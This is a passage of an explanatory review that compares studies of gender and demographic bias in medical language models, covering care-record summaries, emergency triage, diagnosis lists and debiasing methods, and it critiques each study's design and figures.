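| Task | Women, ordinary training | Women, TeDi-BERT | Men, ordinary training | Men, TeDi-BERT |
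|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return to intensive care (higher is better) | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.66 |
| Average error in length of stay, in days (lower is better) | 4.62 | 4.56 | 4.60 | 4.54 |

Predictions improved slightly for both genders. Agmon and colleagues write that the method also reduced the gap between them, but in these rounded figures the gap is 0.02 in both tasks, before and after. Newer trials differ from older ones in many ways besides the number of women, such as the drugs they test and the quality of their methods. Equal gains for men and women suggest that the model benefited from more up-to-date medicine in general. An earlier method by members of the same group, which gave more weight to trials with more women, had worked for word2vec but did not suit BERT well.

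Agmon and colleagues also tested the method from *Null It Out*, which repeatedly removes gender directions from the vectors. This made both predictions worse, and for length of stay the vectors performed worse than those of a BERT model without medical training. They take this as evidence that gender is valuable clinical information. That is plausible, but the model's vectors have only 128 dimensions. If each of the 35 rounds removed one direction, as in the original method, the vectors lost more than a quarter of their dimensions. Some of the decline may therefore be unrelated to gender, and removing 35 random directions for comparison would have shown how much.

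### The same care record for a woman and a man

A more direct test gives a model two versions of the same text that differ only in the patient's gender. Özel and colleagues similarly gave psychiatrists the same case description with the gender chosen at random. In computer science, the test follows from a definition of fairness that Rickman adopts. Under this definition, a program treats a person fairly if its output would be the same had the person belonged to another group. WinoBias applies the same idea to pronouns and jobs by using gender-swapped sentences.

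Rickman used social workers' descriptions of older people who received care from a London local authority. He used Llama 3, a model from Meta, to correct the spelling and then make a gender-swapped copy of each description. He excluded texts that would not describe a comparable situation after the swap, such as those that mentioned domestic violence or a mastectomy, and pairs whose sentences did not match in length. Llama 3, Google's Gemma, and two models from 2019, BART and T5, then summarised the remaining 617 pairs at six maximum lengths.

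To compare the summaries, Rickman measured how positive their language was and counted words on particular themes. One of the three programs considered for measuring sentiment gave different scores to the male and female versions of the original texts, so Rickman did not use it. The word counts for the two newer models were as follows:

| Theme | Llama 3, women | Llama 3, men | Gemma, women | Gemma, men |
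|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical health | 13,696 | 13,618 | 14,391 | 15,065 |
| Mental health | 2,930 | 2,912 | 3,351 | 3,623 |
| Physical appearance | 1,854 | 1,844 | 1,832 | 2,014 |

Llama 3 showed no significant difference between summaries about men and women in sentiment, themes or single words. Gemma used significantly more words on all three themes for men and described their needs more directly. "Disabled" appeared 18 times in the summaries about men and once in those about women, and "unable" appeared 373 times for men and 276 times for women. In one pair of summaries, the man had "delirium, a chest infection, and Covid 19", while the woman had "subsequent health complications". The models hardly ever invented a diagnosis, so the differences came mainly from omissions in the summaries about women.

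The average difference is smaller than such examples suggest. Gemma wrote 3,702 summaries for each gender, so it used about one extra word on physical health for every five or six summaries about men. Rickman argues that such differences could affect who receives care, since care managers form an impression of a person's needs from the record. The study did not test care managers' decisions. Among the older models, BART used more subjective language for men, and T5 more often described men as happy.

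The null result for Llama 3 shows that a gender difference is not inevitable. But Llama 3 had also prepared the texts, which may have helped it summarise them consistently. Rickman also cites a study that found higher gender bias in Llama 3 summaries based on Wikipedia content, so the result may not hold for other kinds of text.

### The same emergency case with different patients

The largest of these experiments covered much more than gender. Omar, Soffer and colleagues (2024), in *Socio-Demographic Biases in Medical Decision-Making by Large Language Models*, gave nine models 500 emergency cases, each in a neutral version and 23 versions that added a label such as "Black", "high-income" or "transgender woman". The models gave 432,000 answers about how urgent each case was, which tests and treatment the patient needed, and whether to recommend a mental health assessment.

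The models recommended mental health assessments more often for transgender women and men, and for gay, lesbian, bisexual and homeless patients, than for patients without a label. They also rated transgender patients' cases as slightly more urgent. These results concern gender identity but do not show whether the models treat women and men differently, because the study compared each group with patients without a label.

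Some of the effect may come from mentioning a label at all. In one case, a 45-year-old had back pain after lifting a heavy box. Two doctors saw no reason for a mental health assessment, but at least five of the nine models recommended one when the case described the patient as transgender, gay or bisexual, and also when it described the patient as heterosexual. The models may treat any mention of sexual orientation as a sign that it matters to the case.

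The version published in *Nature Medicine* in 2025 was larger, with 1,000 cases, 32 variations and more than 1.7 million answers. According to a summary in *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, the models recommended a mental health assessment for some LGBTQIA+ groups six to seven times as often as for other groups. Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025), in *New Model, Old Risks?*, repeated the test with GPT-5 and found no improvement over GPT-4o. Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* reports that the researchers next plan to simulate longer clinical conversations, since a model that gives a single answer to a fixed question cannot ask for more information.

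Wong compared women and men directly, but with only one case. The patient has had a constant headache for two weeks, with blurred vision and morning nausea. Each model answered 30 times for each combination of age and gender. The table shows how often it recommended the emergency room instead of a doctor's appointment or self-care:

| Patient | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4-mini |
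|---|---|---|---|
| Man, 25 | 23.3% | 96.7% | 66.7% |
| Woman, 25 | 0% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| Man, 38 | 33.3% | 100% | 93.3% |
| Woman, 38 | 0% | 100% | 73.3% |
| Man, 65 | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Woman, 65 | 90% | 100% | 100% |

At age 25, the gap was significant in all three models, although the p-value for Gemini was 0.011, not below 0.001 as reported in the abstract. At 38, it was significant only in Gemini, and at 65 there was none. Wong attributes this pattern to idiopathic intracranial hypertension, a rise in pressure inside the skull without a known cause, which is five to nine times as common in women as in men and mostly affects women of childbearing age. According to Wong, the models settle on this diagnosis for young women and recommend an appointment, but consider a brain tumour or other mass for men and send them to the emergency room.

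The diagnoses support this explanation only in part. GPT-5.4-mini mentioned a mass or tumour in a third of its answers about the 25-year-old man and in none about the woman. But Gemini mentioned a mass almost as often for the young woman (87%) as for the young man (97%), and it gave him the diagnosis typical of women in 77% of its answers. Claude gave that diagnosis to most of the 38-year-old women and still sent all of them to the emergency room. The diagnosis alone therefore does not determine how urgent a model rates the case.

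Even so, the case shows how accurate information can lead to a biased decision. The condition is indeed more common in young women, but it can cause permanent loss of vision, so the symptoms need urgent investigation whichever diagnosis is more likely. Wong did not compare the models' answers with those of doctors, and many of the appointments the models recommended were urgent. The 30 repetitions measure how consistently each model answers this one question, not how it responds to women with other symptoms.

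Tsintsiper and colleagues used a wider range of cases. In another part of their study, the models listed the five most likely diagnoses for a male and a female version of each of the 50 cases, ten times per version, and the researchers combined each version's ten lists into one. At the medium setting, at least one diagnosis differed between the male and female lists in 58% of cases for DeepSeek and Gemini, 66% for Claude and 78% for GPT-4o mini.

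These figures probably overstate the effect of sex. Chat models can give different answers to the same question, and the study did not measure how much two sets of ten lists for the same male patient would differ. For GPT-4o mini, the average overlap between the male and female lists fell from 0.76 to 0.50 when the researchers raised the randomness setting, so chance affects the overlap. To isolate the effect of sex, Tsintsiper and colleagues would have to subtract the difference between repeated runs for the same patient.

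Other comparisons also found that results depend on the model and the task. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care* reports that Qwen, one of the three Chinese models it covers, suggested that women needed less pain medication. In *How Can We Diagnose and Treat Bias in Large Language Models*, Benkirane, Kay and Perez-Ortiz (2024) found that gender bias in the models' embeddings varied considerably between medical specialties, and that reducing gender bias could introduce ethnic bias. They also found that a model can reach the right answer through biased reasoning, so a test that checks only the final answer can miss the bias.

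In the systematic review *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models*, 93.7% of the 16 studies that tested for gender bias found it. This figure is a share of studies, though Wong cites the review for the claim that over 90% of models are biased. A study can count as finding bias even if only some of its models show it. Rickman's comparison would probably count, although Llama 3 showed no significant difference.
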